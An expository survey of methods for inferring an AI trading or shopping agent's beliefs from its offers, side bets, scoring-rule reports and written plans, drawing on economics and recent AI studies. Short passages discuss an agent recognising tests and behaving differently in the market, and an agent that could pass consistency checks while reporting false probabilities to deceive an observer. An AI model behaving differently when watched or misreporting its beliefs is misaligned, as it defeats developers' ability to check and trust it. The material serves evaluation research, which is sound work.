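Pooling means taking the same action with several different beliefs. For example, an agent might offer to buy a contract at $0.50 whenever its belief is between 55% and 75%. An observer who knows this can infer the range but not where in the range the belief lies, and seeing the same offer again wouldn't help. But if the agent instead adds random noise, drawn afresh for each trade, an observer can average it out over many trades as long as the agent's belief stays the same.

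If some beliefs lead to an action more often than others, the observer can use Bayes' rule:

chance of a belief after seeing the action ∝ chance before × how often that belief leads to the action.

Suppose an observer thinks that an agent's belief is 40%, 60% or 80%, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. The agent offers $0.50 a fifth of the time if its belief is 40%, always if it is 60%, and half of the time if it is 80%. After seeing the offer, the observer multiplies each belief's chance by how often that belief leads to the offer, which gives 0.05, 0.50 and 0.125. Dividing each by their total gives new chances of 7%, 74% and 19%. The observer's average estimate of the belief is 62%, but reporting only that number would be misleading. If all three beliefs led to the offer equally often, seeing it would not change the chances.

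Agents with different beliefs may also all choose not to trade. In one case in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023), an insider who knows that an asset is worth 1 buys it in the first round only 77% of the time, and otherwise waits in the hope of a better price. Suppose the asset was equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and that an insider who knows it is worthless always waits. Then there is still an 18% chance that an insider who waits knows the asset is worth 1.

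To make these calculations, the observer needs to know how often each belief leads to each action. This is hard to measure in a human trader. The developer of an AI agent can run many copies of it with different information and count how often they take each action, but this works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in the market.

### Shopping agents with a hidden budget

The headphone experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* tested how much an AI buyer reveals under two kinds of instruction. Some buyers received one of six budgets between $50 and $500 and were told to keep it strictly confidential. Others received a description of a customer, such as a graduate student who needs basic headphones for the library or an audiophile who has spent thousands of dollars on a home sound system. The researchers wrote each description to match one of the same six budgets but did not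 state the amount.

The researchers ran 60 conversations of up to four turns for each combination of amount and kind of instruction, 720 in total. The model that read the conversations estimated the most each buyer would pay, and the table shows the average estimates.

| Budget or intended amount | Estimate with a hidden budget | Estimate with a description |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 |
| $100 | $155 | $104 |
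| $150 | $185 | $163 |
| $200 | $185 | $260 |
| $300 | $211 | $377 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 |

The estimate rose by an average of only $0.21 for each $1 increase in the hidden budget, but by $1.00 for each $1 increase in the amount that the researchers had in mind for a description.

The buyers with hidden budgets came close to pooling, which means behaving alike. Their only information about the customer was a budget they couldn't mention, so they tended to ask general questions about features. The other buyers behaved like the customers they represented. The model that read the conversations detected that the student's agent expressed concern about a $40 price difference, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

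To check whether the reading model was simply recognising types of people, the researchers had another model remove jobs, possessions and other personal details from the conversations. The slope fell only to 0.93. When they instead rewrote the original descriptions without words about money, it fell to 0.85. Removing the dollar amounts from the conversations had a larger effect. The estimates still put the six customers in the right order but were far too high, averaging $1,390 for the audiophile. The reading model seems to have relied on the seller's prices to turn its impression of the buyer into a dollar amount.

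The striking difference between the two slopes doesn't show that an agent with a description can't keep a secret, because nobody told those agents to hide how much the customer would pay. There was also no true figure to hide, only the amount the researchers had in mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, so the buyer and the reader may have made the same assumptions about how much an audiophile spends.

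The slope of 0.21 also makes the budgets look better hidden than they were. A seller who knew about this pattern could treat an estimate of $222 as a sign of a large budget and $111 as a sign of a small one. Budgets of $150 and $200 would be much harder to tell apart, because the average estimate was $185 for both.

The experiment suggests that an agent can withhold a number more easily than it can stop a description from affecting its questions and reactions. Similarly, an agent that has read a long report about an event and formed a view of it may reveal that view by what it asks about, even if it never states a probability.

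### Training agents to bargain for profit

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models bargain with one another 15,000 times. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum (their reservation prices). The agents made binding offers separately from their messages, so the researchers could see what each agent had committed to.

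The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling and then made concessions. It captured the largest share of the available gains and reached the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open-weight models to bargain. Training them to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored many of the deals, but the models lost some of the gains.

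These figures don't directly measure how well an opponent could infer a reservation price from the offers. But when an agent learns to open further from its reservation price, its offers, taken at face value, become a less accurate guide to that price. An observer can correct for this if the gap is predictable. For instance, if a seller always opens at 1.8 times its minimum price, an opening offer of $180 implies a minimum of $100.

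Some evidence suggests that imitation training made the models bargain more proportionally. Their share of the gains varied less between cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they had not met in training. But both sides could see the item's description and past prices, so a model could achieve this by scaling its offers to the item's public value. Two sellers with minimum prices of $60 and $100 might then both open at $180, and the offer wouldn't help an opponent work out which minimum a seller had.

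Later offers can narrow the range. A sensible buyer that offers $90 must have a maximum of at least $90. However, Bergemann and colleagues report that general-purpose models sometimes accept deals that violate their own limits. Their reinforcement learning also gave the small models no signal to distinguish sensibly walking away from mistakenly accepting. If one of these models buys at $90, its maximum could be $80.

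## Changing the offers and watching what the agent does

Someone who can run copies of an agent doesn't have to wait for it to make a revealing trade. Suppose the New York agent has read this morning's weather data, and its developer wants to know what chance it gives a hot day. The developer saves the agent's state and starts a copy that must either buy or sell one contract at $0.50. The copy buys, so the developer starts a second copy from the same state and sets the price at $0.75. This one sells. By halving the remaining price range each time, the developer needs seven copies to find, to the nearest cent, the price at which the agent switches from buying to selling. If the agent acts on a probability of 70%, it will buy at $0.69 and sell at $0.71.

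Nobody can do this with a human trader, who would remember the first offer when considering the second and might learn from it or try to look consistent.

Copies of a language model may respond differently to the same offer because the model picks each word partly at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, and higher temperatures give other words more of a chance. If the copies respond differently, the developer can run many of them at each price and look for the price at which half of them buy. With 100 copies at an offer near that price, the share that buys has a standard error of about five percentage points. If that share falls by two points for each extra cent, the standard error of the estimated price is about 2.5 cents.

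### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Economists have used a similar procedure on people since 1964, when Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed it. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) used it to find out what people would pay for a university sweatshirt. Each person states the most they would pay, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, they buy at that price. Otherwise, they buy nothing. The stated amount determines whether they buy but not how much they pay, so they have no reason to misstate it.

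For an event contract with a price drawn evenly from 0 to 1, an agent with a belief of p that states a maximum of r expects to earn

pr − r²/2,

which is largest when r equals p. The New York agent would lose about a third of a cent on average by stating $0.78 instead of $0.70.

People don't always respond as this theory predicts. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites research in which the procedure failed with inexperienced subjects. Side bets at fixed prices may be easier to understand, because each copy only has to choose between buying and selling. According to *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), the procedure may also fail to measure informed preferences if learning about the product is too costly. Likewise, an AI agent that can buy extra weather simulations may not do so for a $1 bet, and its switching price would then reflect less research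 than its large trades do.

### What a side bet removes and what it leaves

The copy doesn't set the price, so it can't add a profit margin. The developer can start every copy with no inventory. A copy that will make only one trade has no later trades to protect, so it lacks the usual reason to bluff. If the copy knows that the price is random and that it may take either side, it can't learn anything from the offer about what other traders know, so there is no adverse selection.

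Side bets still can't separate the agent's belief from the value it puts on money, so the developer has to know the payoffs.

The method also assumes that the offer doesn't change the belief. The estimate would still be correct if the belief moved only partway towards the offered price. For example, if a belief of 70% moved halfway towards each price, the agent would act on 60% at a price of $0.50 and on 75% at a price of $0.80. It would still buy at the first price, sell at the second and switch at $0.70. But if the chance to win money raised the belief by five percentage points at every price, the agent would switch at $0.75.

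There is some evidence that payoffs do change what small language models say they believe. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave models 200 short descriptions, such as a student's first-year record, and asked them to decide whether to act on a possible event, such as the student dropping out. If acting needlessly costs A and failing to act costs B, then acting is worthwhile when the probability is at least

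A/(A + B).

If needless help costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, this threshold is 9.1%. Yamin and colleagues used five thresholds between 9.1% and 90.9%, and presented each choice in eight ways, including as a bet and as a trade. The models, which had at most 12 billion parameters, changed their stated probabilities when payoffs were included, even though the evidence was the same.

More capable models seem to behave more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They presented equivalent decisions as bets, as costs of error and as explicit probability thresholds. For example, a bet at 2 to 1 matched a threshold of 33%. They then fitted the equation

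log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold).

A large β means that the model switches sharply, and α measures a general tendency to act or not to act.

For the most capable models, a single inferred belief for each case predicted choices well, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two kinds of decision and tested it on the third. Weaker models were also more likely to act when their inferred belief was higher, but the relationship was noisy. Choices alone couldn't separate α from a belief that was higher in every case, so they fixed the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centred on its belief.

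### Recovering a model of the world from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can recover its knowledge of its environment from its choices alone. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and doesn't act at random.

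A goal is a list of steps that the agent must complete in order, and the number of steps is its depth. A goal can also contain alternatives, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

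√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 30% of the time. An observer tells it to press the button 50 times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The turn doesn't affect the door, but it shows which option the robot has chosen. The turn, the 50 presses and the 50 results make the depth 101.

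A perfect robot turns right when k is 14, because the door has a 55% chance of opening more than 14 times, and left when k is 15, because the door has a 57% chance of opening at most 15 times. The observer divides 15 by 50 and gets an estimate of 30%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch when k is 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates between 28% and 32%.

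The error bound comes from a form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. The number of times the door opens in N attempts has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). If the agent switches at k*, the door must have at least a (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) chance of opening k* times or more, and at least the same chance of opening k* times or fewer. The inequality then implies that k* is within √[NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)] of the mean. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

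If P is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 and goals of depth 1,001, it is at most about 0.03. A less reliable agent can therefore give a tighter bound if it can pursue deeper goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 could be as large as 0.014, which is more than P itself.

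### An experiment with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an outcome has a 30% chance, 15 straight successes are about as likely as 50 straight failures, so an agent that switches from one run to the other at those lengths reveals a probability estimate of about 30%.

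Each agent learned a model of the environment from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. The algorithm had access to the agents' choices but not their models. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, in percentage points, with ten agents for each amount of training.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
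| 50 | 15.7 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on failure rates. The algorithm still worked fairly well for agents with more training, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

Goals deeper than 100 hardly reduced the error, probably because the algorithm was recovering the agents' models fairly accurately and those models were wrong, especially after only 500 steps. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because Richens and colleagues compared the results with the true environment and not with the agents' models.

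### A mistaken agent

The main form of the theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is competent. Suppose a door opens 75% of the time but a robot thinks it opens 70% of the time. With 50 attempts, the robot will switch when k is 35, and the observer will get the robot's belief of 70%. At that point, the robot has chosen an option with a 25% chance of success over one with a 75% chance. Under the theorem, this is a failure rate of about two thirds, which gives only a loose bound on how far the estimate can be from the truth.

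Richens and colleagues also give a version for this case. It assumes that the agent has a consistent model of the world and chooses nearly as well as possible according to it. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same error bound. This version is closer to what someone studying a trading agent wants, but it assumes that the model exists, whereas the main theorem proves that one can be recovered from a competent agent's choices.

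Both versions require the observer to know the agent's goal. They also require events that can be repeated, so neither works for a one-time event such as tomorrow's weather.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it is competent only at goals it must achieve on its next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If every action has the same chance of opening a door, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

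A side bet avoids this problem because the agent can compare the event with a known price. An agent that buys at $0.69 and sells at $0.71 reveals its belief in one step. The theorem's environment has no prices, so the algorithm has to create a scale by counting repeated attempts.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses a different scale, the probability of a hidden condition. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments, and the hidden condition determines which one works. An observer varies the chance of that condition until the agent changes treatment. If the agent switches when the chance is 40%, it must think both treatments are equally good at 40%, which gives the observer an equation relating the treatments' effects. The theorem combines many such equations. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments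 this would take if the observer saw only sampled choices and not the exact probability of each choice.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. With N attempts, the error is at most

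√[2P(1 − P)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For a P of 0.5, 50 attempts and a failure rate of zero, this is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The observer also has to run the agent repeatedly to learn which option it chooses more often.

The result still holds if the agent can't see the state of the environment, because these goals have no time limit and the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to know at the start which option is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining success by the true state. If success depended only on what the agent observed, and every state looked the same, the agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

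Cifuentes also shows that a choice between two simple runs, as in the experiment, is enough to recover the probabilities. For agents that don't randomise, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the main theorem's 1/√n.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

A developer who has used a test to measure an agent's belief usually wants to predict what the agent will do in the market. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far past behaviour can support such predictions. They assume that the agent maximises its expected payoff and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

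In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the system on patients who are taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at the high level. The observer doesn't know how the treatments would work on the other 60% of patients if their blood pressure were high, or what the system believes about this.

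Treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The system might estimate that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the observer can't predict which it will choose. The range narrows if the observer has also seen the system act correctly in other environments, and widens if the system's beliefs are only approximately correct.

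If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer knows nothing about how, the observer can't use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any decision. A developer who moves a trading agent from a test to a market should therefore change as little as possible and know exactly what has changed.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may notice that an offer is a test and answer it differently. For example, it might act on a probability of 50% in every test but trade on 70% in the market. Running more copies wouldn't help, because they would all give the same misleading answer. Bellot and colleagues don't study this case, but their result on unspecified changes suggests that if being in a real market could affect the agent's choices in any way at all, its test answers can't rule out any behavior there.

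The agent might behave differently in a test than in the market without trying to deceive anyone. A copy that the developer deletes after one choice can't keep its winnings, so the bet is real only if training has made the agent choose as though it were. *Do Language Models Mix?* leaves open whether such tasks are hypothetical or real to a language model. It also cites a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people became more risk-averse when real payoffs grew but not when hypothetical ones did. If an agent has learned the same habit, it may be more cautious in the market than in a test.

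The developer could disguise the tests by restarting the agent from a real moment in its trading history and changing only the offered price. This works best for small changes. If the market price is $0.70, an offer to sell at $0.20 looks like either a test or a sign that the seller knows something.

Disguising the test also brings back adverse selection. The developer could remove it by telling the agent that the price is random, but that would reveal the test. If the agent believes the offers are real, the developer will find two switching prices with a gap between them, like the New York agent's bid and ask quotes, and will have to average their log-odds to recover the agent's belief.

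The developer can partly check the tests by comparing the agent's choices in them with its real ones. Suppose the agent buys 90% of the time when real traders offer it contracts at $0.65, but copies with the same information and inventory buy in only half of the tests at that price. The tests are then a poor guide to the agent's trading. If the two rates match, the developer can have more confidence in the tests, but only at prices close to those the market has offered.

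## Asking for the probability and testing the answer against actions

The New York agent's developer could skip the side bets and ask the agent how likely a hot day is, which takes one question instead of seven copies. But an answer doesn't commit the agent to anything, so the agent can give whichever answer suits it. A proper scoring rule attaches a payment to the answer so that the agent does best by reporting its actual estimate, as long as the answer affects nothing else the agent wants.

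### How an outside stake changes the best answer

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex curve g, meaning one that bends upwards. If the agent reports r, draw the straight line that touches the curve at r. The agent receives the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, write these two payments as

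g(r) + (1 − r)g′(r) and g(r) − r g′(r).

An agent that believes the probability is p expects a payment equal to the line's height at p. The curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the agent expects the highest payment from the line that touches the curve at p, which it gets by reporting p. For example, the payment 1 − (r − Y)² comes from the curve 1 − r(1 − r).

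Now suppose the agent loses (r − Y)² but also gains k times whatever it reports. Apart from a constant, its expected payoff is

kr − (r − p)²,

which is largest when r = p + k/2. If k is 0.1, the agent overstates its belief by 0.05.

Suppose the New York agent pays a penalty of $100 × (r − Y)² and also has ten contracts to sell to customers who will pay a price in dollars equal to whatever probability it reports. It believes a hot day is 70% likely and reports 75%. The exaggeration raises its expected penalty by $0.25 and its sales revenue by $0.50.

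An observer who knows k can subtract k/2 from the report. This fails only near the top of the scale, where every agent with a belief of 95% or more will report 100%. A developer who doesn't know k can increase the penalty. With a penalty ten times as large, the same ten contracts would shift the report by only half a percentage point.

An agent's stake in the event, as opposed to the report, distorts its report only if the value of money to the agent depends on the outcome. Under Armantier and Treich's condition for the best report, the reported odds then equal the belief odds times the weight w, the same form as the equation for the highest price the agent would pay. The building owner's agent believes a hot day is 50% likely but values a dollar 1.5 times as much on a hot day as on other days, so it would report 60%.

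Trading can make an agent's report useless for inferring its belief. Once the full-Kelly bettor has finished trading at $0.40, the most it will pay for another contract is the market price, whether its belief is 45%, 55% or 65%. If someone then offers it a small payment based on a scoring rule, its best report is also 40% in all three cases. Armantier and Treich show more generally that when a cautious agent can bet on the event it is predicting, its report is the same across a range of beliefs.

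Caution also distorts reports when the agent has no outside stake, because a report nearer one half makes the payment less risky. If the payment 1 − (r − Y)² were all the money the agent had, and it maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, it would report 62% when its estimate was 70%. If it had another $1,000, it would report almost exactly 70%.

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions by having people predict the roll of two ten-sided dice. Those who would receive a bonus if the event happened reported lower probabilities for it, as the theory predicts for cautious people. Larger scoring payments increased the bias. Hypothetical payments made the reports less biased but noisier. A developer who raises the penalty to outweigh an outside stake may therefore make a cautious agent's reports worse in another way.

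### Remedies that researchers have tried on people

One remedy is to measure the distortion and reverse it. A researcher asks someone for the probabilities of dice rolls, which are known, and records how far the person's reports are from the correct values. If the person reports 62% for a 70% chance, the researcher reads their 62% for rain tomorrow as 70%. This assumes that the person distorts probabilities for dice and weather in the same way. Healy warns in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that a preference measured in one context often barely predicts behaviour in another.

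A second remedy is the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2013) introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. It rewards a better forecast with a better chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than with a larger payment. If the reported probability is r, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report their true belief, however cautious they are about money. But the prize may be worth more when the event happens, as it would be to the building owner, so the rule doesn't remove the effect of an outside stake.

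Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red and then asked them for that chance, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. When students could see how each possible report would affect their chance of winning $8, 41.5% of their reports were wrong. When students learned only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning, 21.7% of reports were wrong.

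The wrong reports in the first version tended towards one half, and the rule's weak penalties help explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time. This lowers the student's overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and some students may have preferred it because it looked safer. The share of wrong reports was lower, at 32.5%, with a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, though the difference could be random.

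A reanalysis of the same data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards one half. Even so, payments sometimes help. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people gave better forecasts when researchers paid them under a proper rule than when they received nothing. In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Schotter and Trevino (2013) surveyed experiments and concluded that the reported beliefs were meaningful despite the problems. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a more recent comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which paying people under such rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking them.

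In *Belief elicitation and learning*, Holt (2026) recommends offering people a menu of choices rather than making further repairs to the quadratic rule. Such a menu is similar to the side bets a developer can offer to copies of an agent.

The most direct remedy is to remove the stake in the answer. Experimenters can pay people for either their forecast or their bet, chosen at random, so that they can't use one to hedge the other. A developer can go further and start a copy of the agent that has no inventory and whose answer no customer will see. This helps only if the copy can detect that it has no stake and answers accordingly. If training has taught the agent to exaggerate whenever someone asks for a forecast, the copy will probably exaggerate too.

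Researchers can also ask for the forecast separately from the action. People who have just stated a probability may choose differently because of it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with language models by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, with neither included in the other. The model then can't adjust its forecast to justify a decision it has already made.

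### Why paying a language model is a doubtful idea

A student in Danz and colleagues' experiment could take home $8, but a payment to a language model is usually a sentence in its prompt, and there is no obvious reason to think it works as an incentive. Yamin and colleagues argue that researchers can reasonably assume people prefer more money to less, but can't easily justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model. Scores during training are different because they change the model.

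Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition, and in one version of the question they announced a scoring rule based on squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the announcement changed the answers by about as much as repeating the original question did. For Llama 4 Scout, the typical change was 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points when the original question was repeated.

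The announcement may have had little effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 because they were already giving their best estimates, or because they ignored it. The large effect on Llama doesn't show that its answers became more honest. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for a way to check a model's reports without assuming anything about its goals, including that it aims to score well.

### A test that doesn't require the agent's goals

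Suppose an agent reports a probability for each of many events and, in separate conversations, decides what to do about them. The observer later learns which events happened. Yamin and colleagues give two conditions that the data should satisfy if the reports are the beliefs the agent acts on.

The sufficiency condition is that the agent's action should add no information about the outcome once the observer knows the report. For every report r and action a,

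P(Y = 1 | r, a) = P(Y = 1 | r).

An agent might report 60% for each of 100 event contracts, then buy 50 and decline the other 50. If the event happened for 35 of the contracts it bought but only 25 of those it declined, the agent seems to have used information that its reports left out. If the event happened for 30 in each group, the agent passes the test. It would also pass with 40 in each group, even though its forecasts would then be too low, because the test requires the reports to include the information the agent acts on, not to be accurate.

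An agent can satisfy this condition and still respond to its reports in a way that makes no sense. At a fixed price, for example, it might buy when it reports 20% or 80% but sell when it reports 50%. The monotonicity condition rules this out by requiring choices to shift consistently as the report rises. Let d_a be the agent's utility from action a if the event happens, minus its utility from the same action if it doesn't. Then the average

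Σ P(a | r) × d_a

must not fall as r rises. In other words, a higher report should not go with actions that do relatively worse when the event happens. An agent that acts at random doesn't break this rule, because its average stays flat, but a clear pass requires the average to rise.

The observer doesn't need to know d_a, because a computer program can search for values from 0 to 1 that make the average rise with the report. Suppose a model can diagnose a disease, rule it out or decline to decide, and the program tries values of 1, 0 and 0.5 for these actions. If the model chooses them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time at low reports, the average is 0.25. If it chooses them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time at higher reports, the average is 0.5, so these data pass. If no values work, the model's choices don't follow its reports in any consistent way.

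Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some agent that really believes the reports, and chooses sensibly given some set of goals, would produce exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. They also prove that no such agent exists if either condition fails.

Their definition of choosing sensibly is broad. The agent picks the probability of each action to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty, which can be any convex function of those probabilities. This covers agents that make random errors and agents that stay close to a default way of behaving, as many developers train language models to do. The sufficiency condition also holds for people who weigh gains and losses unevenly. The main restriction is that the utility of an action can depend on the outcome but not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour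 by assuming that the agent liked doing what it did in each case, much like the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Results on medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from patient records and a health survey, and the other cases came from probability models built by an expert in children's medicine. The four models tested were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

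All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the outcome from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error, averaged over the four tasks, and how many tasks clearly satisfied the monotonicity condition.

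| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks clearly satisfying monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the three stronger entries, the reports left out fairly little on average, but some gaps were large. On heart disease, for example, knowing DeepSeek-R1's action reduced the error by 22%. In half of the 16 combinations, knowing the action brought no clear improvement.

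Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed. The other six, including all four for diabetes, were consistent with monotonicity, but the models' choices changed too little between some levels of the reported probability for a clear pass.

A model may fail the sufficiency condition because its reports are noisy, not because it is hiding something. When Yamin and colleagues asked the same question again, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model acts on a steady belief of 70% but reports anything from 60% to 80%, its action carries information that any single report lacks. Averaging several reports before running the test would reduce this problem. Yamin and colleagues did rule out miscalibration as an explanation, because all 16 combinations still failed after they adjusted the reports to match the actual rates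 of disease.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reports were consistent with one another. For example, a patient's chance of diabetes should equal the average of the chances given each possible blood pressure result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, including some that did well when their reports were compared with their decisions. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent.

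### Applying the test to quotes and bids

A developer could run the same test on a trading agent by giving two copies identical information, asking one for a probability and letting the other trade. The developer would then group contracts by the reported probability and check whether the trading copy's quotes help predict the outcome within each group. The quotes should also rise with the reported probability.

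The developer doesn't need to undo the agent's shading before running this test. An agent that always sets its ask 0.4 above its belief in log-odds, and its bid 0.4 below, will pass if its reports are honest. So will one that shades by twice as much, because a fixed amount of shading adds no information about the event.

Shading that varies from contract to contract is harder to handle, because the agent's payoffs then depend on more than its action and the outcome. Suppose an agent ignores market prices when forecasting and reports 60% for many contracts, some trading at $0.50 and others at $0.70. It will buy the contracts at $0.50 and sell those at $0.70. If market prices are informative, the events it bets on will happen less often than those it bets against. Its trades would then predict the outcomes even though its reports contained everything it believed.

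The developer can avoid this by comparing only contracts with the same market price, or by drawing the prices at random. The developer should also compare only quotes made with the same inventory, or set the inventory at random. When well-informed customers have just bought many contracts from an agent, the event is more likely and the agent will raise its quotes. If it raised them only to rebuild its inventory, and not because it had learned anything, it would fail the test unfairly. In auctions, the developer should compare bids made against the same number of rivals.

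The test also needs a lot of data. In the example with 50 contracts in each group, the event happened 70% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, but this 20-point gap is only about twice its standard error. For a five-point gap to be about twice its standard error, each group would need nearly 800 contracts.

A more basic limitation is that the test can't detect consistent exaggeration. An agent that always reports p + 0.05 gives the observer as much information as one that reports p, and it still buys more often as its reports rise. It therefore passes both conditions, at least until its reports reach 100%. With only two actions, an agent would pass even if it bought less often as its reports rose, because the program could assign it a preference for losing.

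An observer who knows the agent's payoffs can also measure how far its report is off. If the New York agent reports 75% but switches from buying to selling at $0.70, and a dollar is worth the same to it in any weather, then it has exaggerated by five points. The comparison works only if the agent doesn't also distort its choices. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their test while deceiving the observer. Such an agent could report a false probability and act on it whenever it thought someone was checking, so passing shows only that the observed actions are consistent with the report.

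### Written plans as another kind of report

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can treat this text as another report. The text may contain an explicit probability or an explanation of how the agent turned its estimate into a price.

Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 short plans that language models wrote just before bidding in auctions. Most came from second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid one's valuation. They used keyword lists to mark each plan for 18 features, such as whether the model intended to bid below its valuation or correctly described what the winner would pay. They then applied a set of rules to these features to assign each plan a main strategy. As a check, another language model classified 2,573 of the plans without seeing the bids. Its labels matched the rule-based ones for 64% of plans with a few broad categories,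 but for only 43% with ten narrower ones.

The plans closely predicted the models' bids. Most plans named a dollar amount, and for each of the four main models, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid was between 0.97 and 0.99. The average gap between the two was $0.28 to $0.82, on valuations of up to $49. The stated direction, such as bidding below the valuation, matched the bid for 83% to 98% of plans.

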